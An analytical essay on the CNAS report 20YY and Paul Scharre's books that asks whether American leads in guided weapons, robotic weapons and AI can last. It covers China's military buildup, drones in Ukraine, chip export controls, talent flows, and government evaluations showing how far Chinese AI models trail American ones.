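# The CNAS report 20YY and Paul Scharre on whether a lead in military AI can last

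## Offset strategies and the American lead in guided weapons

An offset strategy is a plan to make up for an opponent's larger forces with better technology and better ways of using it. American defense writers usually count two from the Cold War. The first relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the second, from the 1970s, relied on guided weapons and the sensors and command posts that direct them. The second put the American military ahead of all others for roughly two decades after the Soviet collapse. Since 2014, several writers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have asked what happens when that lead ends, and whether robotic weapons and artificial intelligence could provide another.

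In *20YY* (2014), Robert Work and Shawn Brimley argued that rivals were catching up in guided weapons and that robotic weapons would dominate the next period of war. Work, then chief executive of the think tank CNAS, became deputy secretary of defense within months and used the post until mid-2017 to push a program called the Third Offset. Brimley, CNAS's director of studies, had worked in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had just joined CNAS, contributed to the report and later wrote *Army of None* (2018), on autonomous weapons, and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), on the AI competition between the United States and China.

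All three write about technological superiority, which can mean a lead (having a technology earlier, or in a better form, than a rival) or an advantage (getting better military results than the rival). Germany had a lead in 1943, when it sent the first homing torpedo into combat and sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with radio-guided glide bombs. It gained very little from this lead, since Watts (2007) finds in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* that the guided weapons of the 1940s had no major influence on the course of the war. The US Air Force also wasted a lead for years. Its laser-guided bombs were hitting targets in Southeast Asia from 1968, but the service did not fully embrace them until 1991. The bombs needed clear air, a real drawback over Europe, but Watts also blames a fighter community that prized a pilot's skill at dive bombing and found reasons to ignore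 a weapon that made the skill less important.

### The two Cold War offsets

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground troops as the United States and its main allies had available to defend Western Europe. President Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the American economy, so he relied on the threat of nuclear weapons, both on the battlefield and against the Soviet Union itself. As the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, few people could believe that the United States would answer a tank attack in Germany by starting a war that would destroy American cities.

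By the 1970s the Soviets had also re-equipped their tank armies with weapons about as good as NATO's. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, and William Perry, his head of research, looked for a way to hit those armies before they reached the front. A Pentagon study in 1975 had recommended conventional weapons with "near zero miss," and in 1978 Perry set up the Assault Breaker program to show that such weapons could work at long range. An airborne radar found vehicles deep behind the front, a ground station used the radar data to target them, and missiles scattered small guided anti-tank weapons over them. The 1982 demonstration was small, but it impressed the Soviets. Marshal Ogarkov, head of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in 1984 that such systems could have effects approaching those of nuclear weapons.

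This story is neat partly because it was tidied up later. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* that nobody in Eisenhower's day spoke of a "First Offset," and that Work and his allies told the history partly to win over the Pentagon. A former senior intelligence official who admired the effort called the earlier offsets a useful "myth." A harder problem is that nobody can say whether either offset would have stopped a Warsaw Pact invasion, because none came. The offsets may well have helped to deter one, but successful deterrence leaves little evidence.

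### Why accuracy lets a small force beat a large one

A guided munition corrects its own path towards the target after launch. For Work and Brimley, the most important point is that it is as accurate at its longest range as at its shortest. An unguided shell or bomb misses by more the farther it travels, so to hit a target a commander has to fire or drop many of them or get close.

Planners measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the rounds land. If the misses scatter in a bell curve, the chance that one bomb lands within a distance r of the aim point is 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²). Suppose a bomb must land within 50 feet to destroy its target. Work and Brimley give a CEP of 3,300 feet for American bombers in the Second World War, or about one hit for every 6,300 bombs. They give 400 feet for unguided bombing in Vietnam, or one hit for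 every 93 bombs. The satellite-guided bombs that American B-2s dropped on Serbia in 1999 had a CEP of about 13 feet by Watts's account, so practically every bomb would hit. Real targets move, and hard ones need a closer hit than this, but no plausible correction for these factors would eliminate a difference of thousands to one.

A force with unguided weapons must either mass hundreds of guns or aircraft to be sure of hitting its targets, which makes it easy to find, or move closer and take losses on the way. An opponent with guided weapons can spread out its launchers, keep them beyond the enemy's reach and still concentrate its fire on one place. It also needs far less ammunition, and so fewer trucks and crews to carry it. In an early case in 1945, an American patrol aircraft nearly sank a Japanese destroyer with a radar-guided bomb from 20 nautical miles away, well outside the range of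 the ship's guns.

To hit the destroyer from 20 miles away, a force has to know where it is. A battle network does this by linking sensors, command posts and weapons to find targets and direct fire at them. Britain built one before it had any guided weapons. In 1940 its radars and ground spotters passed warnings to operations centers, which sent fighters to meet the German bombers. The network kept the Germans from achieving surprise, but the fighters still had to attack in mass because their machine guns mostly missed. These mass air battles began to disappear only once air defenders had guided missiles as well as networks.

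The number of weapons still matters against an enemy who can shoot down incoming missiles, because the attacker has to fire enough at once for one or two to get through. Watts judges that attackers have seldom found this difficult. Price is the bigger obstacle. Guided weapons had become as accurate at long range as at short range, but the long-range ones still cost far more. A Tomahawk cruise missile, which can hit a target 1,000 miles away, cost the Navy about $2 million on average, while a satellite-guided bomb, which an aircraft must carry most of the way, cost under $33,000.

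### The "locked in" lead

American forces adopted guided weapons slowly at first and then quickly. Guided munitions made up less than 10 percent of all the munitions they used in the 1991 Gulf War, about 30 percent of air-to-ground weapons in the 1999 air campaign against Serbia, and nearly 65 percent of all munitions in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Work and Brimley treat the 1991 Gulf War as the "defining battle" of the guided-weapons era. This is an awkward choice, since more than nine in ten munitions used in the war were unguided. In some of the most lopsided ground fighting, American tanks destroyed Iraqi T-72s at 3,000 meters or more with ordinary aimed gunfire rather than guided weapons. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, whom Work and Brimley cite in a note, went further and argued that theorists of military revolutions had failed to identify a single truly revolutionary change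 in warfare since 1918. The 2003 campaign is better evidence for Work and Brimley's case, although it was fought against the same army, by then much weakened.

The CNAS report 20YY attributes the length of the lead to decades of decisions in the Pentagon and Congress, which produced investments that "locked in" American superiority for a generation. According to the report, the United States built spy satellites for national leaders during the Cold War and built command networks to survive a nuclear exchange. After 1991 it turned both over to commanders in the field and added the Global Positioning System (GPS), so that bombs could find their targets at night and through cloud. A rival who bought or copied the bomb got only the last part of the system, and the rest took a very long time to build. The Pentagon settled on a single satellite navigation program in 1973 and first used the bombs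 that depended on it in 1999.

Watts, on whose history Work and Brimley draw heavily, puts more weight on cost. He writes that maintaining the GPS satellites cost so much each year that no other country had sustained worldwide coverage of that quality since the Cold War. He adds that armies in 1939–45 found it much easier to copy German armored warfare.

The investments built the American lead in guided weapons, but the lead probably stayed "locked in" for so long because no country rich enough to close it was trying to. The Soviet economy at its height was about 40 percent of the size of the American one, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. If this is right, the length of the guided-weapons lead is a poor guide to how long a similar lead would last against a rival with an economy of comparable size.

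### How weaker opponents answered

Most of America's opponents tried to make its guided weapons less effective rather than match them. In 1999 the Serbian army used concealment and deception to protect much of its force from attack. Al-Qaeda and the Taliban sheltered in caves, and North Korea and Iran built underground facilities. Insurgents in Iraq lived among civilians and attacked at close range, where the ability to hit a target 1,000 miles away was of little use. North Korea also built nuclear weapons, which make it dangerous to use even overwhelming conventional force against it. A few opponents acquired guided weapons for one kind of fight, as Hezbollah did against Israel in 2006, without trying to build a whole battle network.

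Work and Brimley call these the strategies of weaker powers, and they note that the Americans adapted. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces combined surveillance, intelligence and smaller munitions into a system for hunting individuals, in which finding a person took far more effort than killing him. The system was a remarkable piece of engineering, but the insurgents aimed to exhaust American power and will. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021 without ever coming close to the United States in guided weapons, which shows that a country can lose its advantage while keeping its whole lead.

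Meanwhile, guided weapons spread. Iran gave Hezbollah increasingly sophisticated ones, and most modern armies acquired guided rockets and mortar rounds. As early as 2014, Work and Brimley recognized that an irregular force could make a crude guided munition by packing a small commercial drone with explosives.

### China's own offset

China set out to close the American lead in guided weapons. The Pentagon had considered early on that a rival might do this. In November 1993 Michael Vickers, writing for its Office of Net Assessment, described a future war between large states that both had guided munitions and battle networks, and expected the change to take two or three decades. War games on the theme ran from 1995 to 2000. After the attacks of September 2001, the military turned its attention to insurgents. Brimley, Hendrix and colleagues (2018), in *Building the Future Force*, concluded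 that foreseeing the problem had been easier than turning the forecast into a defense program.

In CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), Work and Greg Grant, another CNAS fellow, argued that China has followed an offset strategy in reverse, meant to counter American technology, whereas the American offsets were meant to counter Soviet numbers. They trace it to 1993, when President Jiang Zemin, having watched the Gulf War, told the armed forces to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions." Two humiliations made the effort more urgent. In 1996 the United States responded to Chinese missile tests around Taiwan by sending two aircraft carrier groups, which China could not track. In 1999 American guided bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States blamed wrong coordinates, but the Chinese government did not believe that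 such a capable military could make that mistake.

Work and Grant divide China's strategy into three phases. China would first compete from technological inferiority, looking for ways to beat a better-equipped enemy. It would then reach rough parity in guided munitions and battle networks, perhaps enough to deter the United States from intervening near its coast. Finally, it would establish superiority and push American forces out to the "second island chain," the line of Pacific islands that includes Guam. Chinese defense spending rose by at least 620 percent in real terms between 1996 and 2015, or about 11 percent a year. China put its money and effort into five things: acquiring foreign technology, partly through espionage; crippling the enemy's battle network, which Chinese doctrine calls "systems destruction warfare"; building long-range missiles to strike first; keeping secret weapons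 in reserve for war; and seeking leadership in AI.

China's missiles matter most for the guided-weapons lead, and they show that a rival can catch up without copying. American battle networks relied mainly on aircraft dropping short-range weapons. China chose ballistic missiles, which by 2014 could already reach US bases throughout East Asia. Work explained the choice in a 2019 interview with Strategic Studies Quarterly, *China's Competitive Strategy*. A first-class missile force is far easier to build, train and maintain than a first-class air force. Extending a missile's range is also generally easier than extending an aircraft's, so China could aim to outrange American weapons and fire before US forces were close enough to fire back. Missile crews can also prepare an attack with much less visible activity than a big air operation requires. Defending against missiles is expensive too. 20YY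 assumes two interceptors, at $10 million to $15 million each, for every incoming missile, so stopping a salvo of 100 would cost $2 billion to $3 billion.

China did acquire the missiles, but how far it was following a single three-phase plan is less certain. Work and Grant concede that Chinese strategists do not explicitly describe their aims this way, and they infer the phases in hindsight from military writings and purchases. Work had also spent three years in office arguing for an American response. Still, the main elements of the account do not depend on him. A briefing from the National Defense University, the Pentagon's own college, describes the same 1993 change in Chinese doctrine and a theory of victory in which the enemy "loses the will and ability to resist" once its operational system stops functioning.

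By 2019, some 26 years after Jiang's order, Work and Grant judged China "increasingly close to achieving technological parity," in a passage quoted by the South China Morning Post. The Pentagon's 2025 annual report on China describes 2024 exercises that included practice strikes on US forces in the Pacific, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). So the American lead in long-range guided weapons has narrowed a great deal, and on Work's account China is ahead in some classes of missile. It is unclear whether China would have the advantage in a war, because its missile force has never fought one, and missiles can perform much worse in combat than expected. In Vietnam, American crews fired more than 600 Sparrows, a radar-guided air-to-air missile that was supposed to transform air combat, and fewer than one in ten brought down its target.

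## Robotic weapons in 20YY and Army of None

The American lead in guided weapons was shrinking in 2014, and Work and Brimley expected that to continue. The second half of their report looks ahead to a new war-fighting regime (the weapons, methods and organizations that dominate war in a given period) built around robots. They thought robots could keep a smaller American military effective, but gave good reasons to doubt that anyone would lead in them for long.

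### From guided weapons to swarms

Work and Brimley base the forecast on four trends. First, guided weapons spread to more countries and armed groups, which makes battlefields deadlier. Second, crewed ships and aircraft need stealth or heavy defenses to survive, which raises their price. Troops also cost more to pay, so the American military shrinks. Third, advances in computing, AI and miniaturization make robots cheaper and able to do more without an operator. Fourth, the size of a force starts to matter again, and a military that cannot afford more people or crewed aircraft adds robots instead.

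The cost trend proved the weakest of the four. Compensation per active-duty service member rose 57 percent between 2001 and 2012, and Work and Brimley warned that personnel could take up 46 percent of the defense budget by 2021 if budgets stayed flat or fell. Budgets rose instead, so personnel costs strained the budget less than they had feared.

20YY deliberately gives no date for the arrival of robotic warfare. The "YY" copies the "20XX" of the Pentagon's earlier war games and was meant to avoid an argument about the decade. The report presents the change as certain, but a forecast with no date is hard to prove wrong and gives a planner little help in deciding what to buy this year. The report does expect robotic warfare to develop far faster than guided weapons, which took nearly half a century to get from the first homing torpedoes to the Gulf War.

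Guided weapons let a small force beat a large one as long as the large one kept missing. Work and Brimley argued that once both sides can hit their targets, the side with more weapons and vehicles has the advantage, because it can fire more and absorb more losses. They therefore wanted swarms, which are large groups of robotic vehicles that coordinate with one another and are each cheap enough to lose.

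If a defense shoots down 90 percent of incoming aircraft and drones, a single expensive aircraft has a 10 percent chance of getting through. If the attacker sends 100 cheap drones instead, ten get through on average, and the chance that the defense stops them all is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The swarm also loses strength gradually, while one missile can wipe out a force that depends on a single aircraft. But a swarm is only effective if the drones that get through can do enough damage to matter, and small drones carry small warheads.

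Defending against large numbers of missiles or drones is also expensive. Work and Brimley put the cost of stopping a single ballistic missile at $20 million to $30 million, so an attacker whose missiles cost less can afford to keep firing. The gap is much wider for drones. Scharre (2026) puts the price of an Iranian Shahed attack drone at $35,000, or perhaps as little as $7,000, and the price of the Patriot missile used to shoot it down at $4 million.

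The cost comparison leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. A $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $300 million radar plane. Defense can also become cheaper relative to attack. Work and Brimley hoped that lasers and electromagnetic guns would lower its cost, and interceptor drones are already doing so to some extent. One model, the Merops, costs about $15,000, less than half the higher estimate for a Shahed. Running out of missiles may be a more urgent problem than their cost. By June 2026 the United States had used roughly half its Patriot missiles in a war with Iran that was only a few months old, and Scharre expects replacing them to take years.

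Work and Brimley expected robots to spread quickly because companies that make consumer goods and factory machines pay for much of the progress in robotics and sell to almost anyone. During the Cold War, governments paid for stealth and satellite navigation, so a rival had to repeat the work or steal it. By buying commercial robotics, a small, rich country could field a force out of proportion to its population. It could also surprise the United States, since outsiders would find a robot program harder to spot than tests of a new crewed aircraft.

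### Superiority among similar forces

In 20YY, Work and Brimley urge the Pentagon to prepare now to keep its technological superiority, but they also expect contests between forces with "roughly similar types of offensive and defensive capabilities," in which technical advantages would be hard to see and hard to exploit. In a companion article, Scharre and Brimley give the United States only a "small lead" in robotic systems and say the shift to such systems will come whether or not Americans move first.

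A military without much of a technological lead could still have an advantage if it used its machines better than its rivals did. Work and Brimley suggest that the winners in robotic war will be those who combine people and machines most skillfully. They borrow an example from chess, where teams of people and computers had beaten both the best people and the best computers. This position is more defensible than the call for technological superiority, but the chess example is weaker now because computers have become so strong that a human partner adds little.

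20YY also makes a more modest case for spending money on robots, because the United States could otherwise fall behind. This case holds even if no lead is possible. The United States may have to spend heavily just to keep up, but it should not expect the kind of dominance it had in 1991.

### Work's Third Offset

Work soon got the chance to act on these ideas. In November 2014, about six months after he became deputy secretary, the Pentagon announced the Third Offset. Four days later, according to Breaking Defense's *Adversaries Will Copy ‘Offset Strategy’ Quickly*, he said that the last offset had lasted four decades but the next was unlikely to last that long, because competitors could now steal or duplicate technology very fast.

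Work went further in a January 2015 speech, *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*. He said the planners of the 1950s and 1970s had faced one adversary and could pick an advantage that it would struggle to copy, but he no longer thought that was possible. Instead, he proposed to keep updating the strategy, with some technologies ready within about five years, others for the 2020s, and research that would pay off in the 2030s. At a CNAS forum, he said he could accept "fast followers" as long as the United States was "a fast leader," Breaking Defense reported. In May 2016, he said there would be no "lasting advantage," according to *Pentagon Wants Artificial Intelligence to Defeat Enemy Networks* (2016).

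In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Work came closest to estimating how long the US lead would last. He said the United States was ahead in combining AI with human decision-making, but that this was not the 30- to 40-year advantage of the previous offset, and that the military should think about how to use it over the next 10 to 15 years. He did not say the lead would last that long. Scharre's 2026 essay says the Third Offset persuaded officials that they could "cement an enduring technological advantage." Some of them may have believed this, but Work, who was in charge, had been saying since the first week that the advantage would not last.

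The program was mostly experiments. On the advice of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts, Work put AI and autonomy first and spread them across the whole battle network, from software that helps commanders make decisions to robots that fight beside soldiers. He explained in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016) that he and the defense secretary, Ashton Carter, paid for demonstrations without budgeting to sustain them so that the next administration could choose among them.

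The next administration let the program lapse but kept its ideas. Work's successor chaired the program's steering panel only once, and the panel last met in mid-2018. By then the 2018 National Defense Strategy had adopted Work's main themes, including competition with China and Russia and the importance of AI. Gentile and colleagues count the adoption of these themes as a success, but they also find that the Third Offset, in the short time it ran, produced no set of weapons that offset Chinese and Russian ones. According to an extract in FORCE's *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, the constant updating, with its planning for the "offset after next," never amounted to much more than "institutional brainstorming."

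### The arms race in speed

Scharre had worried about robotic weapons from the start. In January 2014, he and Brimley warned in *Time to Get Ready for War in the Robotic Age* that autonomous weapons could bring great advantages on the battlefield but could also start a war by accident. *Army of None*, published four years later, is largely about that danger. Much of the book is about whether people can keep control of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions once someone has activated them. It also gives two reasons to doubt that any country will keep a lead in these weapons.

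A simpler reason that a lead in robotic weapons may not last is that the weapons spread. By 2018, Scharre reported, at least 90 countries had drones and 16 had armed ones. These figures don't measure quality, and most of the drones were for surveillance. The Israeli Harpy, one of the few fully autonomous weapons in service in 2014, is better evidence. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it without anyone approving the particular target. Israel sold the Harpy to several countries, including China, which reportedly copied it. Work and Brimley had noted in 2014 that the United States had no weapon with comparable autonomy, so it had no lead in this kind of weapon.

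His other reason is speed. A side that lets machines decide when to fire can shoot first, which puts pressure on the other side to do the same. Suppose two navies each cut the time between detecting a threat and firing from ten minutes to ten seconds. Neither gains an advantage over the other, and officers on both sides lose almost all the time they had to notice that an apparent threat was a fishing boat or a software fault.

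In the book's first chapter, Scharre describes a dogfight between two swarms of ten drones, in which the aircraft chose their own maneuvers. When the two swarms were identical, the fight sometimes ended in stalemate. The experiment was small, and real opponents would look for better tactics, but it shows what may happen if software spreads as easily as Scharre expects. Two swarms running the same program react equally fast, so neither gains an advantage from speed.

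Scharre's main evidence that such a race can go wrong comes from the stock market. Trading firms had competed for years to trade a fraction of a second faster than their rivals. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell about 9 percent in an afternoon, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss before the close. Trading programs reacting to one another's sales helped drive this "flash crash," though researchers still argue about what set it off. Regulators responded by adding more automatic halts to trading. Scharre fears a "flash war," in which two countries' weapons react to each other faster than their leaders can step in, and nobody has the authority to halt both sides.

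The analogy with automated trading is inexact. Trading programs make thousands of deals a second, while missiles and ships take minutes or hours to arrive and eventually run out. Generals also have much stronger reasons than traders to keep humans in control. But the analogy still casts doubt on a lasting lead. Faster weapons give an advantage only while the enemy's are slower, and the risk of an accident remains after the enemy has caught up.

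In 2016 Work asked what the United States should do if its rivals built "Terminators" that made decisions faster than American forces did, even if the decisions were worse. General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called this the "Terminator conundrum." Work told his Brookings audience that a human would make every offensive decision to kill, and that he would delegate to machines only where speed was critical, as in cyber defense, electronic warfare and missile defense. The Navy's Aegis system has had an automatic setting since 1986, because sailors cannot pick targets by hand when 60 missiles are coming in at two or three times the speed of sound.

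This line is less clear than it sounds. Minutes later Work described a weapon that a commander would send out with a ranked list of target types (carriers first, then battleships and so on) to find and hit one of them. Because the weapon would choose the ship itself, it would be autonomous on the usual definition, even though a human wrote the list. If the Pentagon official most careful to promise human control could go from that promise to describing an autonomous weapon in one conversation, a military under pressure in a war could also let human control slip.

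### Gilli and Gilli on copying

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) make the most serious case against rapid copying in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They argue that advanced weapons have become harder to imitate as they have grown more complex. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships within a few years. Modern fighters are harder to match. By their count, combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s, and engineers have to make all of these work together. Experienced teams hold much of the knowledge needed to do this, and it does not appear in any blueprint that a spy could steal. China put great effort into its J-20 stealth fighter and had access to stolen American designs, but Gilli and Gilli judge that the J-20 still fell short of the older American F-22.

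This is a good answer to Work's 2014 remarks. Breaking Defense illustrated them with another Chinese fighter, the J-31, because it looked suspiciously like the American F-35. But an aircraft's shape is the easiest part to copy and reveals little about its engines, sensors or software.

This argument is a weaker answer to 20YY, because a cheap drone is not complex in this sense. It consists mainly of motors, a battery, a camera and a radio, which commercial suppliers have already made to work together. Gilli and Gilli argued in 2016 that drone warfare would also spread slowly, because drones need industry, trained people and supporting infrastructure. That was reasonable for large armed drones that depend on satellite links and air bases, but the small drones that followed needed far less.

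### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested both arguments. Ukraine, whose economy is less than a hundredth the size of America's, builds four million drones a year, and drones now cause most Russian casualties, according to Scharre. Russia has built tens of thousands of attack drones from Iranian designs. Work and Brimley were right that cheap drones would be built in large numbers, use commercial technology and spread to weaker powers.

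New ideas also pass quickly from one side to the other, although the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. In 2024 Russia began flying drones that trail a fiber-optic cable and so cannot be jammed, and within about a year Ukraine was using its own in large numbers. Software changes even faster. Greg Grant, Work's former aide, said in Manea's *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025) that Ukrainian engineers routinely patch it within 48 hours to get around new jamming. Grant, who has spent two years visiting Ukrainian front-line units, also said that Russia was expanding its very capable drone units, the best known of which is Rubicon, across its forces. A lead of weeks or months can still save lives and win local fights, but it is much shorter than the decades-long lead the Americans had with guided bombs.

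A lead produced a large advantage at sea, where Ukraine used explosive drone boats and anti-ship missiles to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years. Neither side has gained anything similar on land. Drones watch the front so closely that any large group of troops or vehicles comes under attack within minutes, so neither army can mass for a breakthrough. So far cheap drones have done more to stop attacks than to make them succeed, whereas the swarms in 20YY were supposed to overwhelm an enemy's defenses. Grant is "100% convinced" that Ukraine will change how all militaries fight, though he has a stake in being right as one of the Third Offset's architects.

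Autonomy has come more slowly than cheap drones. Scharre writes that most drones still have a remote pilot or follow simple programmed routes. Many Ukrainian drones can fly the last several hundred meters to a target by themselves if jamming cuts the link. Typically the pilot taps the target on a screen and software guides the drone to it. Because a person still chooses the target, the drone is not a fully autonomous weapon. Work had expected authoritarian governments to automate first, because they trust their people less. In Ukraine, jamming has mattered more than ideology. It has pushed a democracy towards autonomy because drones without autonomy were crashing.

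Gilli and Gilli's argument still holds for the most complex weapons. Ukraine can build millions of drones but depends on foreign suppliers for Patriot missiles. In the 2026 war with Iran, American aircraft struck targets inside Iran, which had no comparable air force and had to respond with missiles and drones. A country can therefore keep a long lead in stealth aircraft while having none in drones.

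How long a lead in large autonomous swarms would last depends on what makes them hard to build. Scharre predicts that thousands of drones will eventually coordinate in real time and hunt for targets over wide areas. If such a swarm requires the kind of engineering that a stealth fighter does, the first country to build one may keep its lead for years. If the main difficulty is developing an AI model that runs on commercial chips, the lead will last only until rivals get a comparable model and enough chips to run it.

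## Data, compute and talent in Four Battlegrounds

How soon a rival can get a comparable AI model depends on what is needed to build one. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre expects four things to decide the competition: data, compute (the hardware used to train and run AI models), talent, and the institutions that put the other three to use.

Scharre leaves algorithms, the methods by which a system learns from data, off his list of battlegrounds because they are "really difficult to control," as he said in an interview about the book, CFR's *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*. AI researchers have published many of their best methods, and those who change jobs take unpublished ones with them, so it is much harder for a government to stop the spread of algorithms than a shipment of chips. Scharre also expected a closer competition than the one over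 stealth aircraft, because AI, like the robots Work and Brimley described, comes largely from commercial companies.

### Data

Scharre disagrees with the many people who expected China to lead in data because it has a huge population and a government with little regard for privacy. He thinks a company's number of users matters more than its home country's population, because a company learns from its own users, wherever they live. In 2023 Facebook and YouTube each had more than 2 billion users, against 1.2 billion for WeChat, the main Chinese messaging app, and few Chinese services other than TikTok had caught on abroad. Chinese companies also can't collect everything the state collects. China restricts corporate data collection more tightly than the United States does, as Siddarth (2023) notes in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, a review of the book.

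Scharre also argues that data collected for one task is rarely useful for another. About half of the world's billion surveillance cameras are in China, but pictures of Chinese faces do little to help a system recognize other faces, and even less to help one fly a fighter jet.

This fits the narrow systems of the time better than it fits language models, which learn from an enormous range of text and can do many different jobs. His conclusion still holds, because much of that text is on the public internet, where both countries can collect it, and neither has gained a clear lead from data.

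### Compute and the chip controls

Scharre thought the United States had a "commanding lead" in compute. Taiwan made 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and China spent more than $400 billion a year on foreign chips. The United States didn't make the most advanced chips either, but the factories that did relied on American technology. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. If the three governments acted together, China would have to reinvent some machinery that is very difficult to build.

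In October 2022 the United States barred China from buying the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Scharre supported the equipment ban but had "some concerns about the chip restrictions themselves." He didn't explain them in the interview, but according to Siddarth, Scharre wants to keep China dependent on foreign chips. A ban on selling chips works against that because it pushes Chinese companies to buy worse chips at home, and their money helps Chinese chipmakers improve.

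Smugglers have also evaded the chip ban, and US policy has been inconsistent. In a 2025 CNAS report, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the smuggling. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which earlier rules had blocked, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Congress has meanwhile been working on a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, which is closer to what Scharre wanted.

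American companies still have far more money to spend on compute. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. On average, each of the four American companies planned to spend roughly nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

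### Talent

According to Scharre, most of the world's top AI researchers came from China but did not stay there. More than half of China's top computer science undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, and 90 percent of those who earned doctorates there stayed. China has over 200 programs to recruit scientists, many aimed at Chinese researchers abroad. Scharre wanted tougher screening against espionage, but he thought cutting off the flow of students would be one of the biggest mistakes the United States could make. With 330 million people, the United States can't train as many engineers as China can with 1.4 billion, but it can recruit from all 8 billion people in the world.

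Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who came to the United States have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, looked up 100 who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

Scharre's figures show how many of China's best students leave, but China has built strong models without them. A 2025 Hoover Institution study by Zegart and Johnston looked at about 200 researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. A company like DeepSeek needs only a few hundred good people who stayed.

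The United States has also become less welcoming to foreign talent. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Read literally, the order covers many of the people Scharre wanted to attract.

### How far behind is China?

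In the 2023 interview, Scharre said that without advanced chips China "simply can't compete in the most advanced AI capability." He also said that China was in many cases only a few months behind breakthroughs such as ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI models' ability. By this measure, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

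The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the US government, found a similar gap of about eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It fits these values to the test results, then looks for an earlier American model of about the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

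Eight months can make a large difference. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with CAISI's estimate. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were close on public science and mathematics tests, where both score near the top. On a private programming test that no developer could have trained for, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 percent. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the answer, but its estimate is more believable because it chose its tests before it saw the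 results.

The gap seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which matched an American model from the previous December, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the best downloadable models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking and other cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

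In July another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in the evaluator Arena's ranking for web page design. The news site Axios ran the story under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later the British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), whose results matter more to a military than a web design ranking. In one test, the models had to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

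Both of Scharre's claims hold if read narrowly. No Chinese company has built the world's best model, and a shortage of chips is a likely reason. But Chinese companies have repeatedly come close to matching it with the chips they could get. Nobody knows how they would do without any, because smuggling and rule changes have let them keep getting some.

### Distillation and open-weight models

Chinese companies have also kept up by distilling American models, which means sending a large number of questions to a strong "teacher" model and training a weaker "student" model on the answers. A developer can get these answers as an ordinary customer, without access to the teacher's parameters or training data. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that chip controls are not enough to preserve a lead, because distillation lets the student's developer skip much of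 the expensive work.

Elbaum's main example makes distillation look cheaper than it is. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable student model for $600, but that paid only for the last step, in which the team used answers from an OpenAI model to improve a model Meta had already trained. A company that wants a student close to the frontier still has to train a strong base model, which takes a lot of chips.

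A model trained by distillation also has trouble learning skills that are missing from the outputs it copies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results at hacking. This is plausible, since American companies put safeguards on the public versions of their models, so rivals have fewer examples of hacking to copy.

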